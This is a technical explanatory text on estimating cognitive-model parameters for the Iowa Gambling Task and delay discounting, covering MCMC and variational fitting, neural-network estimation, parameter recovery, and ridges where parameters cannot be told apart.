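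One safeguard is to compare each person's posterior with the prior. If the two match, the data have added no information. *Practical identifiability in the frame of nonlinear mixed effects models*, which applies this check to a model of red blood cell production, cautions that the prior must treat the parameters as independent and that the range allowed for one must not depend on the value of another. Otherwise, a parameter's posterior can differ from its prior even when the person's choices do not determine that parameter.

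### Sampling the posterior

For most choice models, no formula gives the posterior, so software draws a large sample from it. In Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, the computer moves from one set of parameter values to another so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited values approximates the posterior mean, and their spread shows the remaining uncertainty. Many researchers use Stan, a programming language for such models. Its algorithm, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the slope of the posterior to choose each move and works well when parameters are correlated. hBayesDM supplies ready-made Stan programs for both tasks that fit a model with one line of code.

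Stan works best with parameters that can take any value, but a learning rate must lie between 0 and 1. hBayesDM therefore estimates an unbounded number A′ and converts it to the learning rate with A = Φ(A′), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An A′ of 0 becomes a learning rate of 0.5, and an A′ of −1 becomes 0.16. For loss aversion, which hBayesDM limits to between 0 and 10, it multiplies the result of Φ by 10. For parameters that only need to be positive, the exponential function can convert the unbounded number.

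A prior that looks vague on the transformed scale may not be vague on the original one. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, which covers a different learning task, includes a fit with an "uninformative" normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. The logistic function converts values on this scale to learning rates, so the prior puts about 49 per cent of its probability on learning rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. A uniform prior on learning rates would put 20 per cent there.

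Before using the sample, the researcher has to check that the sampler has converged. hBayesDM runs four chains by default, each from its own random start, and discards the first 1,000 draws of each as warm-up. Converged chains cover the same region of parameter values. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be close to 1, and Ahn and colleagues treat values above 1.1 as a sign of inadequate convergence. They also recommend trace plots, which show each chain's values in order. Well-mixed chains overlap throughout, while a chain that drifts or gets stuck separates from the others.

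### Faster approximations

Sampling can be slow for large groups. Variational inference instead searches for a simple distribution that approximates the posterior. The researcher picks a family of distributions, such as an independent normal distribution for each parameter, and the computer adjusts the means and spreads to match the posterior as closely as that family allows. Ahn and colleagues mention one tool for this, the Variational Bayesian Analysis toolbox for MATLAB, though they think it requires more programming skill than their own tool.

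The simple family of distributions can give accurate estimates but understates the uncertainty around them, particularly in models whose parameters trade off. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.9 in a normal posterior, for example, independent normal distributions cannot represent that correlation, and the best match has only 44 per cent of the true spread for each parameter.

Another shortcut is to train a neural network on simulated choices. Kvam and colleagues simulated 100,000 people for each of three discounting models, drawing parameter values from a broad prior. They then trained a network to estimate each simulated person's parameters from their 27 answers, coded as ones and zeros. Once trained, the network can estimate a real person's parameters almost instantly.

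Most of the network's computing time goes into simulating data (17 seconds) and training (82 seconds), before it estimates any real person's parameters. The whole procedure took 105 seconds for 300 people, compared with 225 for hierarchical sampling, and 120 seconds for 3,000 people, compared with 2,089. On simulated data, the network was about as accurate as the sampler. Kvam and colleagues offer these timings only as an illustration and did not fine-tune the network's settings, so the exact ratios are not very informative, but the network's speed advantage will grow with the number of people.

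The network's estimates still depend on a prior. Training minimizes the squared error over the simulated people, so when someone's answers contain no information about a parameter, the best estimate is that parameter's average in the training set. The estimates therefore shrink toward the simulated population rather than toward the people in the study. On real answers, the two methods agreed almost perfectly on log k, but their estimates of choice consistency correlated at only 0.55. Because the true values are unknown, there is no way to tell which method was closer.

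A basic network also works only with the set of questions it was trained on. Kvam and colleagues describe recurrent layers as a way around this, because such layers can process a sequence of any length. They measure uncertainty by repeating the estimate many times with different random parts of the network switched off, which gives a spread of estimates.

### Checking the method on simulated people

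A converged sampler has described the posterior correctly, but the posterior may still be far from the truth. Parameter recovery tests this on simulated people, whose true parameters the researcher knows:

1. Choose parameter values for each simulated person, such as a learning rate of 0.2 and a choice consistency of 3.
2. Let the model with those values play the same task as the real participants, with the same number of trials.
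3. Fit the model to the simulated choices, using the same method as for the real data.
4. Compare the estimates with the true values, usually by correlating them across people.

A weak correlation between true and recovered parameters means that the code has an error or that the task provides too little information to estimate them. In *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning*, the true and recovered reward learning rates correlated at only 0.48, even though every R-hat was below 1.1.

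The correlation between true and estimated values depends heavily on the true values chosen in the first step. If each estimate of log k equals the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is s/√(s² + 1), where s is the standard deviation of the true values. With s = 3, as in the prior that Kvam and colleagues used, it is 0.95. With s = 1 it is 0.71, and with s = 0.5 it is 0.45. The estimates are equally accurate in all three cases, but a wider range of true values makes the simulated people easier to tell apart. The high correlation may therefore not hold for a real sample of similar people, such as students.

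Wilson and Collins therefore recommend matching the simulated range to the values found in real data. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* does this for a timing task, drawing the simulated values from distributions fitted to the participants' estimates. This is imperfect because estimates do not have the same spread as true values. When both s and the error are 1, the correct correlation is 0.71. Maximum likelihood estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41, and simulating from them would give a correlation of 0.82. Shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71 and would give a correlation of 0.58.

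A high correlation between true and recovered values can also hide bias. If true learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are recovered as 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is wrong and the range has halved. Shrinkage produces this pattern. A plot of recovered against true values shows the bias because the points leave the diagonal. The root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of the errors, also shows it and is about 0.10 in this example. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reports this measure alongside the correlation.

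Plots also show where recovery is poor. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines. They recovered choice consistency well between about 1 and 10 but poorly outside that range, where they also recovered the learning rate less well. They also advise checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with one another. If the simulated values were uncorrelated but the recovered ones are correlated, the parameters are trading off in the fit, and a similar correlation in real data may not reflect a real relationship in people.

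Researchers can use the same procedure to plan a study comparing patients with controls. They simulate two groups that differ by a plausible amount, fit the model to both, and count how often the statistical test detects the difference. The simulated people follow the model exactly, which real people almost certainly do not, so simulated recovery is a best case.

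## Where the parameters of the Iowa models cannot be told apart

Recovery tests of the IGT models often give poor results, even though the simulated players follow the model exactly. This usually happens because two parameters affect choices in nearly the same way, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. A model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameter values. If they can't, the likelihood has a ridge, a line of parameter combinations that fit the data almost equally well. Reporting one point on the ridge as a person's learning rate is therefore an almost arbitrary choice.

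### Learning rate and choice consistency

Under the delta rule, the value of a deck after n draws from it is

E = A·[uₙ + (1 − A)·uₙ₋₁ + (1 − A)²·uₙ₋₂ + …],

where uₙ is the subjective value of the latest card. If A is small and the player has drawn only a few cards from the deck, the powers of 1 − A are all close to 1, and E is about A times the sum of the deck's outcomes. The softmax rule then multiplies E by β, so choices depend on the product A·β and hardly at all on the two numbers separately. Halving A and doubling β leaves them almost unchanged.

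The next table shows this for three players, each with A·β = 0.1. Each draws eight winning cards from deck B and then the $1,250 penalty. As in earlier examples, outcome sensitivity is 0.5, loss aversion is 2, payoffs are in units of $100 and the values of the other decks stay at zero.

| Learning rate A | Choice consistency β | Chance of choosing B after eight wins | Chance of choosing B after the penalty |
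|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 41.0% | 25.7% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 39.5% | 24.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 29.9% | 16.4% |

It takes about 4,000 choices like these to make a learning rate of 0.05 seven times as likely as one of 0.025, but a game has only 100. Telling 0.05 from 0.4 takes only about 100 choices, because at 0.4 the early wins have largely faded by the eighth card. The data can therefore show whether someone learns fast or slowly, but the estimated learning rate of a slow learner is nearly arbitrary.

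This problem is smaller under the decay rule. The rule adds each new card at its full value, so the card's effect on the next choice is β·u, whatever the retention rate. The retention rate can be estimated from how quickly that effect fades, since it fades with every later card, whichever deck the player draws from. The ridge returns only for a player who stays with one deck for a long time. That deck's value settles at u/(1 − A), so raising A from 0.8 to 0.9 while halving β leaves the choices the same.

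The Expectancy Valence model has no separate parameter for the level of choice consistency, β, which is (t/10)^c on trial t. A higher c can still roughly offset a lower learning rate. β stays at 1 when c is 0 and averages about 2.1 over 100 cards when c is 0.5. A player with a c of 0.5 and half the learning rate therefore plays much like one with a c of 0, except in the first few trials.

### Outcome sensitivity and the unit of money

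Suppose that every win and loss had the same size m. Its subjective value would be proportional to m^α, and choices would depend only on β·m^α. Any outcome sensitivity α could then fit the data, as long as β changed to match:

log β = constant − α·log m.

This is a straight line with slope −log m, so the direction of the ridge depends on the unit of money. If money is measured in dollars, raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the value of a $100 win from 10 to about 40, and β has to fall to about a quarter of its value to compensate. If money is measured in units of $100, the same win has a value of 1 for any α, so β does not need to change.

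Dividing payoffs by 100, the default in hBayesDM's ORL program, makes the estimates of α and β less correlated in models that have both. In *A Model-Based fMRI Analysis With Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation*, Ahn, Krawitz and colleagues scaled payoffs the same way, so that the largest net gain was 1 and the largest net loss −11.5. Rescaling makes the estimates easier to compute and interpret, but it adds no information about the player.

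The choices give some information about α because real payoffs differ in size. α sets how a $50 win compares with a $100 win, and how deck B's large penalty compares with its ordinary wins. But loss aversion λ also affects the second comparison. The table shows the total PVL value of ten cards from each deck for three players, with λ set for each player so that deck B's penalty has the same subjective value for all three.

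| Outcome sensitivity α | Loss aversion λ | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −6.85 | 2.22 | 3.04 | 3.54 |
| 0.6 | 1.57 | −4.69 | 2.22 | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −1.52 | 2.22 | 2.88 | 3.50 |

Decks B, C and D are worth nearly the same to the player with a λ of 2 and the player with a λ of 0.96, even though a psychologist would say that losses count double for the first and no more than gains for the second. Only deck A differs much in value between them, and since both like it least, they will draw few cards from it. Their choices will still differ a little from card to card, because a $50 win is worth 0.71 to the first player and 0.57 to the second.

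### Loss aversion depends on a few cards

In the PVL models and in VPP, the loss aversion parameter λ affects a card's value only when the net outcome is negative. Thirty draws from deck B contain about three such cards, and the rest have the same value for any λ. Deck C provides even less information about λ because most of its loss cards net zero. In the original payoffs, only one card in ten from deck C is a net loss, of $25. In the versions with a constant $50 penalty, deck C has no net losses.

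Someone who takes 15 cards from deck A, 30 from B, 25 from C and 30 from D gets about 16 net losses, about half of them from deck A. A player who learns to avoid the bad decks gets fewer. PVL2 applies loss aversion before combining the win and the loss, so in the same game loss aversion would affect about 26 cards.

A single loss also provides little evidence about λ. Take a player with a learning rate of 0.2 and a β of 1 who has drawn one winning card from deck B and then the penalty. If the other decks have a value of zero, the chance of choosing B next is 9.2 per cent if λ is 2 and 2.5 per cent if λ is 4. The probability that the player then avoids deck B for ten cards is 38 per cent if λ is 2 and 77 per cent if λ is 4, so even ten choices without B are only about twice as likely under the higher value. A λ of 2 with a learning rate of 0.41 would explain the avoidance as well as a λ of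 4 with a learning rate of 0.2.

Ligneul traces the problem to the task's design. The decks that pay the most per card also carry the largest total losses, so a player drawn to big wins and a player indifferent to losses choose the same cards, and no model can tell the two apart from their choices. He advises researchers interested in loss aversion to use a different task.

### How well simulated players' parameters come back

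Ligneul tested parameter recovery for six models. For each model, he used the estimates from the 504 real players as the true parameter values for 504 simulated players. Each simulated player drew 100 cards, with payoffs picked at random from those in the real games. He then refitted the model to the simulated choices with the same method. The table gives the correlations between the true and recovered values.

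| Model | Free parameters | Mean correlation | Range across parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectancy Valence | 3 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.83 |
| PVL-Decay | 4 | 0.79 | 0.51–0.94 |
| PVL-Delta | 4 | 0.71 | 0.50–0.86 |
| VPP | 8 | 0.70 | 0.41–0.94 |
| ORL | 5 | 0.77 | 0.65–0.89 |
| VSE | 5 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.95 |

The results largely follow the derivations. Loss aversion had a recovery correlation of only 0.55 in PVL-Delta and 0.48 in VPP. In PVL-Decay, outcome sensitivity was recovered poorly, at 0.52, and Ligneul suspects that loss aversion interfered with it, as the table of decks A to D suggests. PVL-Decay differs from PVL-Delta only in its learning rule, and its parameters were recovered better on average.

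VSE has no loss aversion parameter, which probably explains part of its lead. Its best-recovered parameter was the exploration bonus φ, at 0.95. This figure may be too high, because Ligneul took the true values from estimates made separately for each person, using nearly flat priors, and such estimates are more spread out than people's real values.

Haines, Vassileva and Ahn (2018) had already found in *The outcome‐representation learning model* that no existing model was best at both predicting choices and recovering parameters. Using data from 393 people, they offered ORL as the best compromise. Ligneul also ranks ORL above PVL-Delta and VPP for parameter recovery, although he puts VSE and PVL-Decay slightly ahead of it.

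Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures for ORL in *BioLLMAgent*, which embeds the model in a system that also uses a language model. They report recovery for three groups from an earlier study: 38 amphetamine users, 43 heroin users and 48 healthy controls, with 100 cards per person.

| Group | Reward learning rate | Punishment learning rate | Decay K | Frequency weight βF | Perseverance weight βP |
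|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine users | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Heroin users | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Healthy controls | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Zuo and colleagues describe the recovery of the learning rates and K as moderate but acceptable, though whether it is acceptable depends on the purpose. If true and recovered values follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that the estimates rank two randomly chosen players correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. At a correlation of 0.92, the figure is about 87 per cent. A study could use the learning rates to compare large groups, but they are too imprecise to describe one patient.

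It makes sense that the learning rates are harder to estimate than the two weights. Nearly every choice provides evidence about βP, because the player either returns to a recent deck or doesn't, while a learning rate affects choices only through changes in a deck's value over several draws. K is harder to estimate than βP because the effect of the last draw depends on the ratio βP/(1 + K), so only the effects of older draws can separate the two.

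ORL avoids the ridge between learning rate and choice consistency. Its consistency is fixed at 1 and its expected value has no weight. If both learning rates fall by half, the effect of expected value falls, and no other parameter can restore it. A higher βF could restore only the effect of win frequency. This may be why the lowest correlation for any ORL parameter in Ligneul's test was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for PVL-Delta.

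### Estimates for a single player

Group averages can look reasonable even when the estimates for individuals are poor. Ahn, Krawitz and colleagues simulated 30 players choosing 100 cards each, using PVL-Decay with parameter values estimated from real participants in a brain-imaging study. When they fitted each player separately by maximum likelihood, one of several methods they tried, some estimates were at the edge of the allowed range, a sign that 100 choices did not contain enough information.

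Fitting one set of values to all 30 players at once did not solve the problem. The shared estimates of the retention rate and choice consistency were close to the players' average, but those of outcome sensitivity and loss aversion were far from it. Hierarchical Bayesian estimates were the most accurate overall, and for the retention rate they tracked differences between players despite the shrinkage. This is consistent with the argument that the decay rule has a clearly detectable effect on choices.

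The true values in this test were hierarchical estimates, which lie closer together than real people's values. This favors a method that pulls estimates toward the mean. But Ahn and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they drew the true values at random.

The simpler Expectancy Valence model has the same difficulty. Wetzels and colleagues showed how hard it is to fit to one player's data and proposed hierarchical estimation as the remedy. Humphries, Bruno and colleagues (2014), in *The expectancy valence model of the Iowa Gambling Task*, then fitted it with Bayesian methods that let the parameters vary between individuals. Their data came from several drug-using groups and from other people who had taken the task more than once. Some individuals' posterior distributions had two separate peaks.

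A posterior with two separate peaks is a worse problem than one with a single broad peak. Suppose a player's attention weight could plausibly be about 0.2 or about 0.8, but not 0.5. The posterior mean would be near 0.5, which describes the player badly in either case. Humphries and colleagues conclude that such estimates are ambiguous and have little psychological meaning. Their result also suggests that modeling players as members of a group doesn't always settle which explanation is right.

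### Why VSE is hard to sample

VSE had the best recovery in Ligneul's test, but Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues had trouble fitting it in their 2024 study. They first tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but its chains rarely converged. They suspected the chains got stuck at local optima, and used variational inference instead. They think the same difficulty might explain why Ligneul also used a variational method.

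Another contributing cause may lie in VSE's equations. After a visit, a deck's exploration weight, Explore, falls to zero and then grows by α·(φ − Explore) on each trial, where α is the learning rate. While the weight is small compared with φ, it grows by about α·φ per trial, so it depends almost entirely on the product of the two parameters. With φ at 2 and α at 0.1, the weight is 0.20, 0.38 and 0.54 after one, two and three trials. With φ at 4 and α at 0.05, it is 0.20, 0.39 and 0.57.

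The two versions give clearly different weights only when a player goes many trials without choosing a deck. After 20 such trials, the weights are 1.76 and 2.57. If α is zero, φ drops out of the model. Because φ is unbounded, a sampler can then move through a huge range of values that all fit equally well.

Variational inference always returns an answer, even when the posterior has a ridge or a second peak. Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues approximated the posterior with independent normal distributions, which understate the uncertainty when parameters trade off. Researchers who fit VSE this way do not get the warning that unconverged chains would give, so they should check parameter recovery in a simulation that matches their own sample.

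### More cards

The simplest remedy is a longer game. If doubling the number of cards halves the error variance, a recovery correlation of 0.68 would rise to about 0.79 with 200 cards and 0.88 with 400. These figures are optimistic, because many players settle on one or two decks. After that, each new card mostly confirms a known preference and adds little information about how fast the player learned or how they react to the penalties in decks they have abandoned.

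A longer game would also not separate parameters that lie on a true ridge. In the example with learning rates of 0.025 and 0.05, even 400 cards are far fewer than the roughly 4,000 choices needed. Changing the payoffs would help more, for instance by adding a deck with large wins and small losses. But researchers could no longer compare their results directly with the existing IGT literature, because the task would be different.

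### Fixing a parameter or the choice rule

Humphries and colleagues tried a version of the Expectancy Valence model in which the consistency parameter was the same for everyone, leaving two parameters that varied between people. The estimates became clearer and easier to interpret. Ligneul similarly left loss aversion out of VSE.

Fixing a parameter removes the ridge by assumption, and any real differences in that parameter then appear in the estimates of the other parameters. Suppose patients and controls both have a learning rate of 0.05, but β is 2 for the patients and 4 for the controls. A researcher who fixes β at 2 for everyone will estimate a learning rate of about 0.05 for the patients and 0.1 for the controls, and will conclude that patients learn more slowly when they only choose less consistently.

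Another option is to replace the softmax rule. Hunt (2020) found considerable uncertainty in parameter recovery for short, simple learning tasks, and traced it to different parameter combinations that could plausibly produce the same sequence of choices. Recovery in simulated data improved with the epsilon-greedy rule, under which a player chooses at random on a fixed share of trials and otherwise takes the option with the highest value.

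Recovery improves because doubling all the values does not change the choice probabilities under the epsilon-greedy rule, so the learning rate cannot trade off against choice consistency. But good recovery in simulations shows only that a model's parameters are easy to estimate, and the epsilon-greedy rule may still describe people badly. For example, it predicts that a player choosing at random is as likely to pick the worst deck as the second best.

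### Informative priors

An informative prior favors part of the ridge. If earlier studies suggest that β is usually between 1 and 3, then a product A·β of 0.1 implies a learning rate between about 0.03 and 0.1. The result depends on the accuracy of those studies, and estimates from other IGT models may also lie on a ridge. A prior from healthy volunteers can also bias estimates for patients, whose consistency may be lower.

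Hierarchical estimation improves accuracy on average but often barely improves the ranking of players. If all the players' estimates are equally uncertain and share the same prior, shrinkage moves them toward the mean by the same fraction, so their order and their correlation with the true values don't change. This is a reasonable first approximation for the IGT, since everyone in a study usually draws the same number of cards. The correlation can improve when some players' choices are much more informative than others', or when the prior describes how the parameters vary together.

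### Response times

Response times provide a second measurement on every trial, because people tend to decide more slowly when two options seem nearly equal. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choices between two options, describes a decision as evidence that builds up at an average rate v until it reaches a boundary at distance a on either side. With a noise level of 1,

P(better option) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2av)],

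mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. Choices alone reveal only the product a·v. The decision time depends on the two numbers differently, so a researcher with both kinds of data can separate how strongly the options' values drive the decision from how cautious the person is. Choice consistency in the softmax rule mixes the two.

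Separating a from v still does not separate the learning rate A from consistency. If v is s times the difference between two decks' values, and the values are about A times the sums of their outcomes, then v depends on s·A, and halving A while doubling s changes neither the choices nor the times. Response times make each trial more informative, and can show whether someone who seems inconsistent was answering too fast to have thought, but for slow learners the ridge between A and s remains.

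Using response times is also harder in practice because the IGT has four decks, which require a model with several competing accumulators instead of the simple formulas above. Many existing data sets include only deck choices and payoffs, not response times.

For slow learners under the delta rule, researchers can report the product A·β instead of the two parameters separately. The product measures how strongly a single card moves the next choice, and researchers can estimate it from 100 cards much better than either parameter alone. However, a low product could mean either that a group learns slowly or that it chooses inconsistently.

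## Where discounting parameters cannot be told apart

Discounting models usually have fewer parameters than models of the IGT, but they also have ridges, along which different parameter values fit almost equally well. It can be impossible to estimate even the hyperbolic model's two parameters, k and β, from one person's answers. How well the answers determine the parameters depends mostly on which questions the researcher asked.

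### People who always give the same answer

Suppose someone waits on all 27 items of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. The item that takes the lowest k to make both options equally attractive is $54 today or $55 in 117 days, where that k is 0.00016. If the person chooses consistently, their k must be below 0.00016, but we can't tell how far below from their answers, because a k of 0.0001 and a k of 0.00001 predict the same 27 choices. The two values differ little in money, since $100 in a year is worth $96.50 today at the higher rate and $99.60 at the lower one. But on the logarithmic scale that most researchers analyse, they are as far apart as 0.01 and 0.1.

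If someone always waits for the later money, the estimate of k reflects the prior or the lower limit the researcher set on k, much as it reflects the prior or the upper limit for someone who always takes the immediate money. If 5 people in a group of 50 always wait, moving the lower limit from 0.0001 to 0.00001 can lower the group's typical k by about a fifth.

Even the bound of 0.00016 holds only for people who choose consistently. With β at 0.1, someone with a k of 0.0004 still waits for the $55 on 46 per cent of occasions.

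Ahn and colleagues had the same problem at the other end of the scale when they tested patients with substance use disorders. They first capped k at 0.1, and some patients' estimates reached the cap. After 15 patients they raised it to 1, and no estimate reached it. Lopez-Guzman, Konova and colleagues (2018), in *Risk preferences impose a hidden distortion on measures of choice impulsivity*, instead excluded every session in which a participant always chose the same option. That avoids arbitrary numbers, but it removes the most patient and most impatient people, who may matter most to a study of impulsivity.

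### A discount rate with no fixed unit

In Rachlin's model, V = A / (1 + kD^s), the unit of k (1/days^s) differs between people with different time sensitivities s. When D is 1, D^s is also 1 for any s, so k describes how much value a reward loses after one unit of time. Changing the unit of time can therefore change which of two people appears more impulsive.

| | Person with s = 1 | Person with s = 0.5 |
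|---|---|---|
| k, with delays in days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| k, with delays in years | 3.65 | 0.96 |
| Value of $100 in 7 days | $93 | $88 |
| Value of $100 in a year | $22 | $51 |
| Delay at which half the value is gone | 100 days | 400 days |

The person with s = 0.5 has a k five times higher than the other person's when delay is measured in days, but about four times lower when it is measured in years. Both rankings are valid because this person discounts more over the first weeks and less over a year, and a single value of k cannot describe both.

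The changing unit of k also makes k and s correlate even when nothing in people's behavior connects them. For example, if a reward loses half its value after 100 days for three people with s at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, their values of k are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 when time is measured in days. If the researcher measures time in units of 100 days, all three have a k of 1 and the correlation disappears. Vincent and Stewart (2020), in *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting*, call such a correlation an artifact and warn that it may invalidate comparisons between participants, conditions, groups and studies.

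The corrected form described earlier, V = A / (1 + (kD)^s), removes the problem. In the table, the corrected k per day is 0.01 for the person with s = 1 and 0.0025 for the person with s = 0.5, a ratio of four to one that stays the same in any unit of time. The correction adds no information about s.

Vincent and Stewart add that even the hyperbolic model, in which k always has the unit 1/days, may be affected. This could happen, for example, if a person's true curve has s = 0.5 but the researcher fits a hyperbola. For the person in the table, a question with a 7-day delay implies a hyperbolic k of 0.019, and one with a 186-day delay implies 0.0037. Studies that use different delays would then report different discount rates for the same person.

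### Three curves, the same 27 answers

Correcting the units does not solve the problem of estimating s. The table shows three people under the corrected model, with k chosen so that they value a reward one month away almost equally.

| Time sensitivity s | Corrected k per day | $100 in 7 days | $100 in 30 days | $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0034 | $87 | $76 | $47 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | $93 | $77 | $22 |
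| 1.5 | 0.0143 | $97 | $78 | $8 |

If they choose consistently, all three give the same answers to the whole questionnaire, even though $100 in a year is worth six times as much to one of them as to another. They wait for the larger reward on the 12 items with indifference rates of 0.016 and above, and take the money today on the other 15.

The questionnaire cannot separate the three people because it pairs long waits with small gains. Every item with a wait of more than 100 days offers only 2 to 14 per cent extra, which all three turn down. The large gains come with short waits, and all three accept those. Given a choice between $30 today and $100 in a year, only the person with s = 0.5 would wait. Replacing the $30 with $15 would separate the other two.

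Kvam and colleagues also had difficulty recovering s, but they suspected a different feature of the questionnaire, that the sooner option is always immediate. An immediate reward keeps its full value under any s, so each question tests the curve at only one delay. They simulated new sets of 20 to 200 questions, many with a delay on both options, and recovered s no better. One design by Ballard and colleagues always offered $100 immediately but combined every later amount with every delay, and all the parameters of Rachlin's model had recovery correlations above 0.7. Whether the sooner option is immediate therefore seems to matter less than the range of later amounts and delays.

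Two other things probably lowered recovery in the new simulations. The true values of s had a standard deviation of only 0.3, which makes simulated people hard to rank. Many of these people also had such extreme discount rates that they would nearly always choose the same option, and such choices give no information about the shape of their curve.

In the Myerson and Green model, V = A / (1 + kD)^s, s and k are also hard to tell apart when kD is small, because (1 + kD)^s is then close to 1 + skD and choices depend on the product of s and k. In the same design with $100 available immediately, the recovery correlation for s was only 0.45 to 0.47.

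The direct difference model has a curvature parameter u for money, a curvature parameter v for time, and a weight w on money. For one participant whom Kvam and colleagues examined closely, all three parameters were strongly correlated in the posterior. Fixing v at 0.7 removed nearly all of the correlation but did not make the estimates of u and w noticeably more precise. On real questionnaire answers, the network's estimates of u were negatively correlated with those of the hierarchical sampler, mainly because of a few outliers. The two methods agreed on w.

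### Curved utility looks like impatience

The standard hyperbolic model assumes that $100 is worth twice as much to a person as $50. If each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, the larger sum is less tempting than the model assumes, and the person may take the smaller, sooner sum without being impatient.

Suppose subjective value is the amount to the power α, with α = 0.7. The choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days is then a toss-up when

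k = [(75/55)^0.7 − 1] / 61 ≈ 0.004,

compared with 0.006 when value is proportional to money. A researcher who ignores the curvature overstates this person's discount rate by half. The error is larger for questions with larger gains. For $31 today or $85 in 7 days, the toss-up rate is 0.15 instead of 0.25.

Adding α as a free parameter doesn't solve the problem. Under exponential discounting with curved utility, a person prefers to wait when

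α·log(A_later / A_sooner) > k·(D_later − D_sooner).

Halving both α and k leaves every preference unchanged, whatever questions the researcher asks. The two parameters could be estimated separately only from the randomness in the answers, and that requires the softmax rule to be exactly right.

The hyperbolic model has a different ridge. A^α / (1 + kD) gives the same preferences as A / (1 + kD)^(1/α), which is the Myerson and Green model with s = 1/α. An α of 0.7 is therefore indistinguishable from an s of 1.43, and researchers cannot tell from a fitted s whether the curvature comes from how the person values money or how they perceive time.

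Lopez-Guzman and colleagues estimated α from a separate task, in which 56 adults from the general community made 64 choices between $5 for sure and a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning up to $66. A person with α = 1 is indifferent between $5 and a 50 per cent chance of $10, while a person with α = 0.7 needs the prize to be about $13.50. The participants also made 102 choices between money that day and money 5 to 150 days later, and one randomly chosen answer from either task counted for real money. The researchers then fixed α at each person's estimate from the first task and fitted k and β to the discounting choices.

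After exclusions, the data comprised two sessions from each of 39 people. Estimates of α ranged from 0.1 to 2.17, with a median of 0.61. At that median, being indifferent between $55 and $75 implies a k of 0.0034. The corrected model predicted held-out choices better in most sessions, with no additional free parameters. Under the standard model, more risk-averse people appeared more impulsive, with a correlation of −0.45 between log α and log k. The correlation was −0.02 under the corrected model.

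This is good evidence that the standard k partly measures risk aversion. The analysis counted each session separately, but a correlation of −0.45 would be significant even in 39 people. The size of the correction is less certain, because it assumes that people value money the same way in lotteries and in choices over time, and economists disagree about that. According to Ballard and colleagues, the evidence suggests that value is closer to proportional to the amount in choices over time. If so, a correction based on lotteries goes too far and makes risk-averse people look more patient than they are.

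Because of this confound, the standard model overestimates patients' impulsivity relative to controls if the patients are more risk-averse, and underestimates it if they are less so. Kirby, Petry and Bickel found a twofold difference in k between heroin users and controls, which is about as large as the error that an α of 0.6 produces for one person. But curvature could explain that difference only if the heroin users were more risk-averse than the controls.

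### Eleven models, three sets of questions

Ballard and colleagues tested how much these problems matter in practice. They fitted 11 models to real answers from each of three experiments. From each fit, they drew 100 combinations of parameter values, keeping each person's values together to preserve any correlation between parameters. They used each combination to simulate answers to the same questions 100 times, then estimated the parameters separately from each set of answers. This produced 330,000 simulated sets of answers (3 × 11 × 100 × 100).

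| Questions | People in the original data | Questions per person | Sooner option | Recovery in the exponential and hyperbolic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary Choice Questionnaire | 262 | 27 | Immediate | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| $100 now against every combination of 20 amounts and 19 delays | 38 | 380 | Immediate | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Questions tailored to each person to produce particular effects | 37 | 300 | After 2 to 40 days | Poor, with k essentially lost |

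On the questionnaire, no parameter in the exponential, hyperbolic, Rachlin, constant-sensitivity, proportional difference or additive utility model had a recovery correlation above 0.66. The five other models each had at least one parameter with a correlation as low as 0.02. With 380 questions, recovery was worse for models with more parameters. The ITCH, additive utility and trade-off models each still had a parameter with a correlation below 0.1, even though the additive utility model had fitted the real answers well.

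The number of questions matters, but it isn't enough on its own. The tailored design's 300 questions recovered most models far worse than the 380 did. Ballard and colleagues point out that in two of its three sets of questions, most people chose the same option at least 85 per cent of the time. Many combinations of parameters are compatible with such nearly uniform answers, as they are for the respondent who waits on all 27 items.

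In the tailored experiment, each person answered three sets of 100 questions, designed to bring out the common difference effect, the magnitude effect, and the effect of doubling both delays. Ballard and colleagues could therefore estimate the same person's parameters three times. The 11 models had 37 parameters in total. For the three pairs of question sets, 5, 7 and 9 of these parameters had estimates with a credible correlation, meaning that the 95 per cent interval excluded zero. Only two parameters had credible correlations for all three pairs: the threshold of the proportional difference model and the constant in the ITCH model. Both measure a general leaning toward one option.

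The data cannot show that most of these parameters are unstable traits. Suppose a parameter is perfectly stable and its estimates from each set correlate at 0.4 with the true values. If the errors are independent, the two sets of estimates will correlate at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With 37 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.33 to be distinguishable from zero. Perfectly stable parameters would often fail this test, and Ballard and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

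### Good and bad recovery from the same questionnaire

Kvam and colleagues got much better results with the same 27 questions. They report that both their neural network and their hierarchical sampler accurately recovered the hyperbolic model's two parameters, except at very low and very high discount rates.

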